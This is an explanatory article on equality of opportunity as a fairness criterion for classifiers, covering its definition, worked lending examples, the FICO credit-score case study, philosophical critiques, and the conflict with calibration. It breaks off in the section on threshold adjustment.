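# Equality of opportunity as a fairness criterion, and pairing favourable cases across groups to meet it

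## What does equality of opportunity require of a classifier?

Equality of opportunity is a fairness criterion for automated decisions about people. It requires that everyone who merits a favourable decision have the same chance of getting it, whatever their sex, race or age. In lending, the criterion concerns only people who would repay a loan. If a bank's model approves 90% of the men who would repay, it must approve 90% of the women who would repay. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the criterion its name in machine learning and the definition now in common use.

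A model can fail the criterion without anyone intending it. For example, a credit score may be better at identifying reliable borrowers in one group than in another, so reliable borrowers in the second group are denied loans more often.

### Classifiers, outcomes and groups

A classifier is a rule that turns information about a person into a decision. For a loan, the information (the features, X) might include income and credit history. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The true outcome, Y, is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if they would default. A lender learns Y only later, so a supervised learning program fits the rule to past borrowers whose outcomes the lender knows. Many classifiers compute a score, where a higher score means repayment is more likely, and then approve everyone whose score is above a threshold.

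A person with Y = 1 is a favourable case, and the share of favourable cases in a group is the group's base rate. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic on which decisions should not discriminate. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories that United States law protects. Some papers write S instead of A and call it the "sensitive attribute". When there are two groups, A is 0 or 1.

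The most familiar measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right. Accuracy lumps two different mistakes together, and fairness criteria need them apart:

- The true positive rate is the share of favourable cases that get the favourable decision, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The rest of the favourable cases are false negatives: people who would have repaid and got no loan.
- The false positive rate is the share of unfavourable cases that get the favourable decision, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). In lending these are loans that go bad.

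The labels cause much confusion. As *Classification* points out, people who build default predictors often call default the "positive" class, which swaps the names of the two kinds of error. An equal "false positive rate" can therefore protect either good borrowers or bad ones, depending on the convention a paper follows.

Many recent classifiers are neural networks that can be split into two parts. The encoder turns a person's features into a list of numbers, the representation Z, and the prediction head turns Z into a score or a decision. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) uses this layout for tables of personal data. For Adult, a standard dataset of census records in which the task is to predict high income, its encoder has three hidden layers of 64 units and its head has one hidden layer of 16. Because the head receives only Z, two people with the same Z get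 the same decision. *FairContrast* therefore pursues equality of opportunity inside the encoder, by training it to give high-earning men and high-earning women similar representations.

### Three criteria side by side

Hardt and colleagues say that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity if

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Equality of opportunity requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate in both groups. It doesn't constrain how the classifier treats people with Y = 0, so a lender could approve 5% of the defaulters in one group and 50% in the other and still meet the criterion.

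They derive this as a relaxation of a stricter condition, equalized odds, which requires the same equality for Y = 0 as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must then match across groups. Equivalently, the decision Ŷ must be independent of group membership A given the outcome Y, so decision rates may differ between groups only as far as their outcomes do.

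Demographic parity, an older and simpler idea, leaves Y out:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Every group gets favourable decisions at the same rate, whoever would repay.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, proposed much the same criterion, but started from errors rather than opportunities. They call it "disparate mistreatment" when misclassification rates differ between groups, and they list five rates that one might equalise: the overall error rate, the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and two error rates computed among people who received the same decision. The choice depends on which mistake does the harm. For pretrial detention they suggest equal false positive rates, because jailing an innocent person is the worse error. For loans they suggest equal false negative rates, so that lenders do not refuse a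 larger share of deserving applicants in one group than in another. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so their condition for loans is equivalent to equality of opportunity. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, credit both teams with proposing the idea concurrently and independently.

Researchers on educational and employment testing worked through similar conditions in the 1960s and 1970s, before either team. *Classification* traces a relaxed form of equalized odds to a 1971 paper by Richard Darlington, who stated it in terms of correlations. It also finds equal true and false positive rates in a 1978 review of test fairness by Mary Lewis. The machine learning community rediscovered this work later.

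### A worked example with 200 applicants

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group 0, 80 would repay and 20 would default. In group 1, 50 would repay and 50 would default. The base rates of repayment are 80% and 50%. The table shows five ways of deciding who gets a loan.

| Decision rule | Group 0: repayers and defaulters approved | Group 1: repayers and defaulters approved | Equality of opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
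|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 80 of 80, 0 of 20 | 50 of 50, 0 of 50 | Met (100%, 100%) | Met | Fails (80%, 50%) |
| Imperfect score, one threshold | 72 of 80, 4 of 20 | 35 of 50, 10 of 50 | Fails (90%, 70%) | Fails | Fails (76%, 45%) |
| Lower threshold for group 1 | 72 of 80, 4 of 20 | 45 of 50, 20 of 50 | Met (90%, 90%) | Fails: false positive rates 20%, 40% | Fails (76%, 65%) |
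| Lower threshold for group 1, more defaulters approved in group 0 | 72 of 80, 8 of 20 | 45 of 50, 20 of 50 | Met (90%, 90%) | Met: false positive rates 40%, 40% | Fails (80%, 65%) |
| Careful choice in group 0, lottery in group 1 | 50 of 80, 0 of 20 | 25 of 50, 25 of 50 | Fails (62.5%, 50%) | Fails | Met (50%, 50%) |

A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly the people who will repay. In both groups, its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero, so it meets equality of opportunity and equalized odds. It violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points, only because the groups' base rates differ by that much. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, since a decision that matches the actual outcome in every case can hardly be discriminatory.

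The lottery exposes a second weakness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described in 2012. The lender approves 50 people who are sure to repay from group 0 and 50 people chosen at random from group 1. The approval rates are equal, but half of the approved borrowers in group 1 then default, while none in group 0 do. This can happen without malice, because a lender with little past data on group 1 may be able to do no better than guess. *Classification* adds that choosing carelessly in one group gives that group a bad track record, which later looks like evidence against it.

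A line of algebra explains why the fourth rule still fails demographic parity after all that correction. Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates. The approval rate in group a is

TPR × pₐ + FPR × (1 − pₐ).

If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves

(TPR − FPR) × (p₀ − p₁).

For the fourth rule, that is (0.9 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, the gap between 80% and 65%. The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and a classifier with equal TPR and FPR approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. *Classification* proves the corresponding result for scores, that equalized odds and demographic parity cannot both hold when the outcome is binary, the base rates differ and the score carries any information about the outcome. The formula also implies that as a classifier that satisfies equalized odds improves,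 its approval gap gets closer to the full difference in base rates.

Equality of opportunity alone is more flexible. A lender could approve 72 repayers and 3 defaulters in group 0, and 45 repayers and 30 defaulters in group 1. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 90% and an approval rate of 75%, so the lender would meet both equality of opportunity and demographic parity. The false positive rate would be 15% in group 0 and 60% in group 1.

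A lender can also satisfy all three criteria trivially, by approving all 200 applicants or refusing all 200. The criteria limit the differences between groups but not the level of error, so they are useful only alongside a measure of how good the decisions are. Hardt and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the chosen criterion.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

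Hardt and colleagues dismiss "fairness through unawareness", which means removing A from the data, as ineffective. Other features usually contain redundant encodings of A, so A can still be predicted from them.

The encodings need not be obvious. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One such clue is a very weak predictor of a person's sex, but a classifier that combines the many clues in a browsing history can infer sex quite accurately. Retinal photographs also allow very accurate predictions of sex. If the original classifier used A, a classifier trained without A will find the same information in the remaining features and compute essentially the same function. A company predicting income from DNA would have a similar problem, since DNA encodes ancestry, which correlates with income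 in some countries. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove the information about ancestry.

A rule that uses neither group membership nor a proxy for it can still make more mistakes in one group if its features are less informative about that group. Zafar and colleagues illustrate this with six fictitious pedestrians, three men and three women, whom the police may stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. The police can observe only whether someone has a bulge in their clothing and whether they are near a crime scene. A rule that stops anyone with either sign treats people with the same signs identically, whatever their sex. But it catches both armed men and only one of the two armed women, because the other woman shows neither sign.

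Another classifier in their example has equal error rates for men and women, but it achieves this by letting an armed man pass and stopping an unarmed woman who shows exactly the same signs. Equal error rates and identical treatment of people with identical features are separate requirements, and they can conflict when the features predict better in one group than in another.

### The FICO case study

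Hardt and colleagues applied the criteria to American credit scores to find out what each would cost a real lender. Their data came from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which used a nationally representative random sample of 301,536 credit records from the credit bureau TransUnion, as of June 2003. The study gives this figure as the number of scores, but the Federal Reserve's tables show that only 232,467 of the records had a score. The tables also show that 174,047 people in the study's four racial groups had both a score and a known outcome: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian.

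The scores are TransUnion's TransRisk scores, which the study treats as FICO scores, the best-known family of credit scores in the United States. They range from 300 to 850. A person counts as a defaulter if they fall at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months. The data on race come from people's applications for Social Security cards. Before 1981 the form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", so the Federal Reserve used a statistical model to estimate how earlier applicants would have answered the later question, which had more options.

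These scores were calculated without race, because the credit records contained no demographic information except, in most cases, a date of birth. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is the median person's score, the Federal Reserve still found mean scores of 54.8 for Asian, 54.0 for white, 38.2 for Hispanic and 25.6 for Black individuals.

Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that breaks even on loans to people with a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. At that score, 82% of people do not default on any account, so one bad loan must cost the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times what one good loan earns. The lender then chooses thresholds to maximise profit under one of five rules.

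| Rule | How the lender sets its thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, the score at which 82% of that group do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% overall do not default | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | Same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same share of non-defaulters and same share of defaulters qualifies in each group | 80.2% |
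| Demographic parity | Same share of all people qualifies in each group | 69.8% |

Ignoring race reduces the lender's profit very little, but it barely helps the people whom the score underrates. Under both the race-blind and the maximum-profit rule, Black people who would not default find it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. A single threshold of 620 applies to everyone, but a much larger share of Black non-defaulters score below it. Under demographic parity, Black non-defaulters qualify more easily than other non-defaulters. The thresholds for equality of opportunity lie in between.

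*Classification* reran the exercise assuming that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. When the classifier maximized profit, the Asian group's true positive rate was twice the Black group's. When it satisfied demographic parity, the Black group's false positive rate was more than three times the Asian group's.

Equality of opportunity gives up 7.2% of the maximum profit, and demographic parity gives up 30.2%. These percentages should not be generalized far beyond this case, because the analysis used only aggregate statistics and could move thresholds but not retrain the score. *Classification* notes that being unable to retrain may make every constraint look more expensive than it has to be. The analysis also used default on *any* account as the outcome, because its higher rate shows the difference between equality of opportunity and equalized odds more clearly, whereas someone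 with a score of 620 has only about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. The ranking of the rules is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

### Why equalized odds costs more

Equalized odds reduces the profit by 19.8%, well over twice the reduction under equality of opportunity, although it adds only one more equation. The difference is due to how well the score predicts in each group.

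When a lender lowers the threshold for a group, it accepts more people who would repay and also more who would default. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. A higher curve means a more informative score, because the lender can accept the same share of repayers with fewer defaulters. In the credit data, the white group has the highest curve. The score predicts less well for the minority groups, even for Asian people, who score slightly higher than white people on average.

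Equality of opportunity requires every group to have the same true positive rate, which is the height on this plot, but each group may have the lowest false positive rate that its own curve allows at that height. The lender therefore keeps the full benefit of its better information about white applicants. The drawback is that defaulters in minority groups are more likely to get loans than white defaulters are.

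Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, on or below every group's curve. The lender cannot raise the lowest curve without better data, so it has to make worse decisions in the groups where it has good information. Between the third and fourth rows of the loan table, the lender moves from equality of opportunity to equalized odds by approving four more defaulters in group 0. No repayer in either group gains, and at the costs in the credit study each of those four loans cancels the earnings from between four and five good ones. Hardt and colleagues write that such a classifier "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". A profit-seeking lender in this position also becomes more cautious overall, and non-defaulters of every race find it slightly harder to get a loan.

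The credit data are now more than twenty years old, but newer data still show the disparity that equality of opportunity is meant to rule out. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people, using a newer score, VantageScore 4.0. Among people who had no delinquency in the next four years, Black individuals had scores 71 points lower on average than white individuals, and people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of the income distribution scored about 76 points lower than those whose parents were in the top fifth. A lender with a single cutoff would therefore turn away a larger share of the reliable borrowers in the lower-scoring groups. Comparing people with equal scores instead of equal outcomes suggests the opposite bias. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black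 and 47% of white individuals fell delinquent within four years, so by this test the score overrates Black borrowers relative to white borrowers.

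## Is an equal true positive rate the right thing to ask for?

Political philosophers debated equality of opportunity for decades before anyone wrote it as an equation, and most wanted more from it than an equal true positive rate. Hardt and colleagues quote a White House report that called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring, but they cite no philosophers. Gajane and Pechenizkiy soon linked the criterion to John Rawls, the American philosopher who shaped much of the modern debate, and later papers compared the doctrines with the metrics in detail. The criterion captures part of the narrowest philosophical ideal well but hardly any of the broader ones.

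### Careers open to talents

The narrowest ideal is formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents". It opposes awarding positions on the basis of guild privileges, noble birth or nepotism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* entry, anyone may apply for a desirable position, the selectors judge applications on their merits, and the best-qualified applicant gets the post. For bank loans, the ideal means that a bank should consider any applicant and lend according to the profit it expects.

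The race-blind lender in the credit study, which ranks everybody by score and lends from the top down, comes close to selecting on merit. A lender that equalizes true positive rates needs no lottery, only a fixed threshold for each group, but it has to turn down some applicants while lending to others with lower scores. Equalized odds strays further from selection on merit, because it generally requires a lottery among applicants whose scores fall between two thresholds. According to the encyclopedia, a lottery violates formal equality of opportunity if the selectors could feasibly have ranked the applicants by merit.

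In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) argue that the formal ideal also requires a test that is equally valid for every group. Their example is the SAT, an American college admission test. Its scores overstate the potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understate the potential of those who can't. Such a test violates the formal ideal even if the examiners know nothing about anyone's background. The criterion captures this part of the philosophical tradition best, because a score that underrates the reliable members of one group will usually give that group a lower true positive rate.

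The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a case that shows how much this leaves out. A hereditary warrior class opens its ranks to anyone who passes a test of military skill, but only the children of the rich pass, because everyone else is poorly nourished. Suppose, in a slightly milder version, that 100 rich and 900 poor candidates take the test, that 40 of the rich and 9 of the poor would make capable warriors, and that the test picks out exactly those 49. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups, so the test fully satisfies equality of opportunity in the statistical sense, even though it admits 40% of the rich candidates and 1% of the poor ones.

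### Equal prospects for equal talent

In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) objected to the principle of careers open to talents because it lets social luck determine who gets to develop a talent. Under his alternative, fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects of success, whatever their initial place in society. He thought this required rules against excessive accumulations of wealth and schools that even out class barriers.

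The statistical criterion has the same form. Rawls wanted people with the same talent and ambition to have the same chance of success whatever their social class, and Hardt and colleagues want people who would repay a loan to have the same chance of approval whatever their protected attribute. But Rawls meant the talent and ambition that people bring to school and work, whereas the ability to repay a loan is partly a product of school, work and inheritance. The criterion does not help a gifted child who grew up hungry in the warrior society, because that child counts as an unfavourable case.

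Rawls also confined his principles to the basic institutions of a society. He wrote that they do not apply to distributing particular goods to particular, named people, which is what a bank does when it decides on a loan. So a bank could neither satisfy nor violate his principle through its choice of classifier.

Even the full Rawlsian principle has a gap that also affects classifiers. The encyclopedia describes a society that instils ambition in boys and quashes it in girls. Equally talented women end up in less desirable jobs, but because they also have less ambition, the principle is not violated. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite this "stunted ambition" as a criticism of equality of opportunity in machine learning. The problem may be harder to see with a classifier, because a woman who never applies for the loan or the job does not appear in the data.

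### Effort compared within a group

Rawls remarked that even the willingness to make an effort depends on happy family and social circumstances. The economist John Roemer developed a theory to address this problem. His *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002) divides the causes of a person's success into circumstances, for which society does not hold the person responsible, and effort, for which it does. People with the same circumstances form a type. Because circumstances also affect how much effort people make, Roemer measures effort by a person's rank within their type.

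In Roemer's example, effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged type. Someone with an effort of 1.25 has tried harder than everyone else in the disadvantaged type but harder than only a quarter of the advantaged type. Roemer wants people with the same effort rank within their types to do equally well. Usually no policy can achieve this at every rank, so he takes the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank and chooses the policy that maximizes the average of these outcomes.

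Now suppose a job requires an effort of at least 1.2, and an employer identifies and hires everyone who meets this standard. It hires 80% of the advantaged type and 5% of the disadvantaged type, and the true positive rate is 100% for both. For Roemer this is badly unequal, because the median members of the two types have tried equally hard, but only the advantaged one is hired.

Roemer's method treats any difference within a type as effort, which he admits attributes too much to effort if the types leave out a circumstance such as natural talent. Jenkins objects that the method assumes we can compare the effort of people in radically unequal circumstances. Arif Khan and colleagues add that it identifies who is best in each type but gives no way to choose between the best of one type and the best of another.

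### Translating the doctrines into metrics

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) translates these doctrines into conditions on a classifier. It defines a person's advantage as the benefit they get minus the benefit they deserve. If people who would repay deserve a loan and people who would default do not, the advantage is Ŷ − Y. This is −1 for a repayer the lender refuses, +1 for a defaulter it approves, and 0 for everyone else.

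The Rawlsian condition is then that people who deserve the same benefit have the same distribution of advantage in every group. For repayers this means equal true positive rates, and for defaulters equal false positive rates, so the condition amounts to equalized odds. An equal true positive rate applies the condition to repayers alone. Other assumptions about desert lead to other metrics:

| Metric that must be equal across groups | What a person deserves | What a person gets | Doctrine |
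|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawls |
| True and false positive rates (equalized odds) | The true outcome | The decision | Rawls |
| Accuracy | The same for everyone | The size of the error | Rawls |
| Predictive values: the shares of approvals and of refusals that prove correct | The decision | The true outcome | Roemer |

The table applies the label "Rawlsian" to three metrics that usually conflict, so the label is little reason to choose any of them. The column on desert is the useful part of the table. Anyone who uses equalized odds assumes that people with the same recorded outcome are equally deserving, while using an equal true positive rate means assuming this only of people with the favourable outcome.

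Arif Khan and colleagues also link equalized odds to Rawls, but for a different reason. They argue that if talent and motivation are equally common in every group, a competition based on them should have the same success rate in every group. That argument supports demographic parity, whereas equalized odds lets success rates differ between groups whenever recorded outcomes do. An equal true positive rate is therefore closer to the principle of careers open to talents, applied with a valid test, than to Rawls.

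### Outcomes that record past discrimination

The assumption about desert is weakest when discrimination has affected the recorded outcome. Sometimes the record is wrong. Suppose a firm trains a hiring model on supervisors' ratings. In each of two groups, 50 of 100 employees do good work, but biased supervisors give good ratings to all 50 in group 0 and only 40 in group 1. A model that reproduces the ratings exactly has a measured true positive rate of 100% in both groups. Among the employees who do good work, however, the rate is 100% in group 0 and 80% in group 1. The measured rates don't reveal the discrimination because the model's predictions are checked against ratings that contain the same error.

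In other cases the record is accurate but reflects earlier injustice. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a borrower with bad credit who gets a loan at an interest rate so high that it causes a default, which worsens the borrower's credit for the next application. They also describe women in banking who get smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men, and later lose a formally fair contest for a senior post because by then the men really are better qualified. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering". An equal true positive rate among qualified candidates would not reveal it.

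Hardt and colleagues accept the point for false records. They write that their criterion depends on a reliable target variable, and that anyone who defines or collects one has to scrutinize it with knowledge of the field. Supervised learning in general also depends on a reliable target variable, but that doesn't help someone auditing a model, because a biased label can make the model look fair as well as accurate.

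Equal true positive rates are easier to defend when the records are accurate but have unjust causes. A bank needs customers who will repay, not customers who, as Arif Khan and colleagues put it, would repay "were their unlucky circumstances different". They regard the formal ideal as suitable for most lending but prefer a broader one for university admissions, where a place is itself a chance to become qualified. Demographic parity does not use the label at all. Gajane and Pechenizkiy consider this useful in fields with a well-documented history of discrimination, but giving someone a loan they cannot repay does not undo an injustice.

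### The people who would default

The credit study found that under an equal true positive rate, defaulters from minority groups can get loans more easily than white defaulters. This gives white defaulters some grounds for complaint, even if nobody who would default has a claim to a loan. An approved defaulter still receives a windfall, which Heidari and colleagues count as +1, and one group receives more of these windfalls than the other.

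Hardt and colleagues defend the asymmetry by pointing to the incentives it creates. A lender that only maximizes profit may decide that a small group is not worth learning to classify, and so refuse many reliable people in it. If the lender must approve the same share of reliable people in every group, it has to approve more defaulters in groups where it predicts badly. The lender then bears the cost of its poor predictions and can reduce that cost by collecting better data, which the applicants cannot do for it.

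This defence works best when an undeserved approval helps the recipient and harms no one. But a default can damage the borrower's credit for years. In the loan example, the lender that approved 3 defaulters in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would leave ten times as many people in group 1 with a default on their record. Wrongly releasing a defendant before trial may also harm someone else. In such cases the false positive rates matter in their own right, even if equalizing them has serious drawbacks.

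### The conflict with calibration

A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the favourable outcome, and likewise for every other score. It is natural to want this, because a given score then carries the same information in every group. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a calibrated score cannot also have the same average in every group both among people who have the favourable outcome and among people who don't.

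The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, m₁ the average score of its repayers and m₀ the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p, and therefore m₀ = (1 − m₁) × p / (1 − p).

With the loan example's base rates of 80% and 50%, this gives m₀ = 4 × (1 − m₁) in group 0 and m₀ = 1 − m₁ in group 1. Both averages can match across the groups only if m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

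Alexandra Chouldechova published a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. Write PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay. Counting the approved repayers and defaulters in a group gives

FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

If two groups have different base rates, they cannot have the same TPR, FPR and PPV all at once, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. In the loan table, the lender that satisfied equalized odds approved 80 borrowers in group 0, of whom 8 default (10%), and 65 in group 1, of whom 20 default (31%). An investor who bought these loans would be right to value them differently by group.

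These theorems rule out equalized odds but not an equal true positive rate on its own. For example, a lender could approve 72 repayers and 8 defaulters in group 0, and 45 repayers and 5 defaulters in group 1. Both groups would have a true positive rate and a PPV of 90%, with false positive rates of 40% and 10%. Calibrated scores could likewise average 0.9 for repayers in both groups, while averaging 0.4 for defaulters in group 0 and 0.1 for defaulters in group 1. But the lender would have to recognize defaulters much better in the group with the lower base rate, and in the credit data the score predicts less well for minorities. In practice, a lender with a calibrated score usually has to use different cutoffs for different groups or accept unequal true positive rates.

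Hardt and colleagues deny that calibration protects anyone from discrimination. If a score's predicted risks are equally well-founded in every group, the score already contains everything that group membership could add to the prediction, and they take this as a sign that it makes full use of the protected attribute. Heidari and colleagues see the theorems as a clash between incompatible assumptions about what people deserve. Arif Khan and colleagues see them as a clash between formal and broader ideals, no more surprising than any other conflict of values. That last reading seems too simple, because calibration and equal error rates are both ways of saying that a test is equally valid for everyone, so the conflict arises within the formal ideal.

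### Error rates and the mix of risks

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error rates are a poor guide to how a decision-maker treats people, because they also depend on how risk is distributed in each group. Suppose every applicant has either a 90% or a 40% chance of repaying, and the lender knows which and approves only those with a 90% chance.

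| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance | 80, of whom 72 repay | 20, of whom 18 repay |
| Applicants with a 40% chance | 20, of whom 8 repay | 80, of whom 32 repay |
| True positive rate | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| False positive rate | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

The lender treats people with the same chance of repaying in the same way, and its predictions are calibrated, but its true positive rates still differ by 54 percentage points between the groups. To raise group 1's rate to 90%, it would have to approve about 84% of the group's applicants with a 40% chance of repaying, and three in five of those borrowers would default. It would reject applicants in group 0 with the same chance.

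The philosopher Brian Hedden made the point in 2021 with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and goes into one of two rooms. A program reads the mark and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. This seems fair to everyone, but the error rates will generally differ between the rooms if they contain different mixes of coins. Hedden concluded that, of the statistical criteria commonly proposed, only calibration within groups could plausibly be necessary for fairness. Robert Long, also in 2021, argued that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant.

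The best reply is that a borrower's 40% chance of repayment usually describes what the lender knows, whereas a fair reading of a coin's mark could not be improved. With better information, the lender could separate the 32 repayers in group 1 from the 48 defaulters, and with perfect information both true positive rates would be 100%. Until then, under a single cutoff, the reliable people in group 1 are harmed most by the uncertainty. Hardt and colleagues want to shift this "burden of uncertainty" to the decision-maker, who can invest in a better model.

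The disagreement is about whether the uncertainty can be reduced and who should bear its consequences in the meantime. If a lender has already used all the information it could get, Hedden's argument is strong and a gap in true positive rates is weak evidence of unfair treatment. But if the lender has never gathered good data on a group, the gap measures something it could fix. True positive rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

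### Two scenarios with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues prove a more general version of this limitation. They call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint statistics of the decision or score, the true outcome Y and the protected attribute A. Equality of opportunity, equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration are all oblivious. The proof describes two situations that call for different moral judgments but produce the same joint statistics. For convenience, A and Y take the values 1 and −1 in both, and each value of A is equally common.

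In Scenario I, the outcome Y is favourable for 88% of people whose protected attribute A is 1 and 12% of those whose A is −1. A feature X₁, such as the language someone speaks at home, reveals A but contains no other information about Y. Another feature, X₂, such as a financial record, equals Y plus random noise, so it is related to A only through Y. The most accurate score, X₁ + X₂, gives people a bonus or a penalty for their group, which looks like profiling. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is X₂ alone.

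In Scenario II, a single feature X₃, such as income, is correlated with A and directly determines the chance of repayment. Once the lender knows someone's income, group membership doesn't help predict repayment. The most accurate score is X₃, which doesn't seem discriminatory. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to use X₃ − A, which subtracts one from the scores of people with A = 1 and adds one to the scores of people with A = −1.

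Two applicants, one from each group, can both get 0.5 on the most accurate score. Each then has a 73% chance of the favourable outcome, and in both scenarios the correction changes their scores to −0.5 for A = 1 and 1.5 for A = −1. In Scenario I, the correction removes a bonus and a penalty for group membership, leaving each person's own record. In Scenario II, it gives two people with identical incomes different scores because of their group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

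X₃ is distributed so that the outcome, the protected attribute and both scores have the same joint distribution in the two scenarios. With a cutoff of zero, for example, the most accurate score approves 98% of the favourable cases with A = 1 and 50% of those with A = −1 in either scenario. This score is also calibrated in both scenarios. The corrected score is not calibrated in either, because at a corrected score of zero the chance of the favourable outcome is 88% in one group and 12% in the other. Any oblivious test that rejects the most accurate score in Scenario I must also reject it in Scenario II.

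More data of the same kind would not help. Even with all three features, an analyst would find only that X₃ = X₁ + X₂, which is consistent with both causal explanations. To choose between them, the analyst has to know what the features mean or make causal assumptions.

Hardt and colleagues therefore advise "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness". Neither meeting nor failing their criterion is enough to show whether a classifier is fair. A gap such as 98% against 50% is a reason to investigate, and the investigation has to start with what goes into the score and where its outcome labels came from.

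## Why align the representation instead of adjusting thresholds?

A lender that wants to close a gap in true positive rates can keep its existing score and change its cutoffs without retraining its model, as the imaginary lender in the credit study did. This takes little work, is easy to explain and, under some conditions, is close to the best that any method can do. Training an encoder to give the groups similar representations is slower and less certain, so a lender needs a reason to prefer it.

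### One threshold per group

Hardt and colleagues start from past cases for which the lender knows the score, the outcome and the group. These are enough to draw a separate ROC curve for each group. The lender then goes through four steps:

1. Pick a candidate true positive rate, such as 90%.
2. In each group, find the threshold that 90% of the repayers score above.
3. Read each group's false positive rate off its curve at that threshold, and add up the cost of all the mistakes.
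4. Repeat with other candidate rates and keep the cheapest.

The table does this for the 200 loan applicants from the earlier example, assuming that every mistake costs the same.

| True positive rate in both groups | False positive rates (group 0, group 1) | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5%, 20% | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| 80% | 10%, 28% | 26 | 16 | 42 |
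| 90% | 20%, 40% | 13 | 24 | 37 |
| 100% | 70%, 90% | 0 | 59 | 59 |

The best of these rates is 90%. If a bad loan cost four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the best rate would be 70%. As the rate increases, the total cost falls to a single minimum and then rises, so a simple search finds the best rate quickly.

Unlike equalized odds, equality of opportunity can be met by adjusting thresholds without randomizing any decisions. A continuous ROC curve passes through every true positive rate, so each group has a threshold that gives exactly the chosen rate.

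A lottery becomes necessary if many people share the same score, because no threshold can separate them. The extreme case is a model that outputs only yes or no. Suppose the lender has lost its scores and has only the decisions from its single-threshold rule, which approved 90% of repayers in group 0 and 70% in group 1. To bring group 1 up to 90%, it would have to approve two-thirds of the group's refused applicants at random. That would add 10 of the 15 refused repayers but also about 27 of the 40 refused defaulters, which would raise the group's false positive rate from 20% to 73%. With the scores, the lender could have reached the same true positive rate with a false positive rate of 40%.

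### How close thresholds come to the best possible rule

Let R* be the best possible score, the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about a person, including their group. Among people in the same group with the same R*, the remaining features don't help predict who will repay, so a rule that distinguishes between these people is no better than one that gives them all the same chance of approval. A lender with R* can therefore find the best rule satisfying equality of opportunity by looking only at R* and the group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule with equal true positive rates always consists of one threshold per group.

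Real scores are imperfect, and Hardt and colleagues bound the damage. Choose any threshold, and compare the share of people above it under the real score with the share above it under R*. Do this separately for each combination of group and outcome, and let d be the largest difference at any threshold. If no mistake costs more than 1, then

expected loss with adjusted thresholds ≤ lowest possible loss under equality of opportunity + 2√2 × d.

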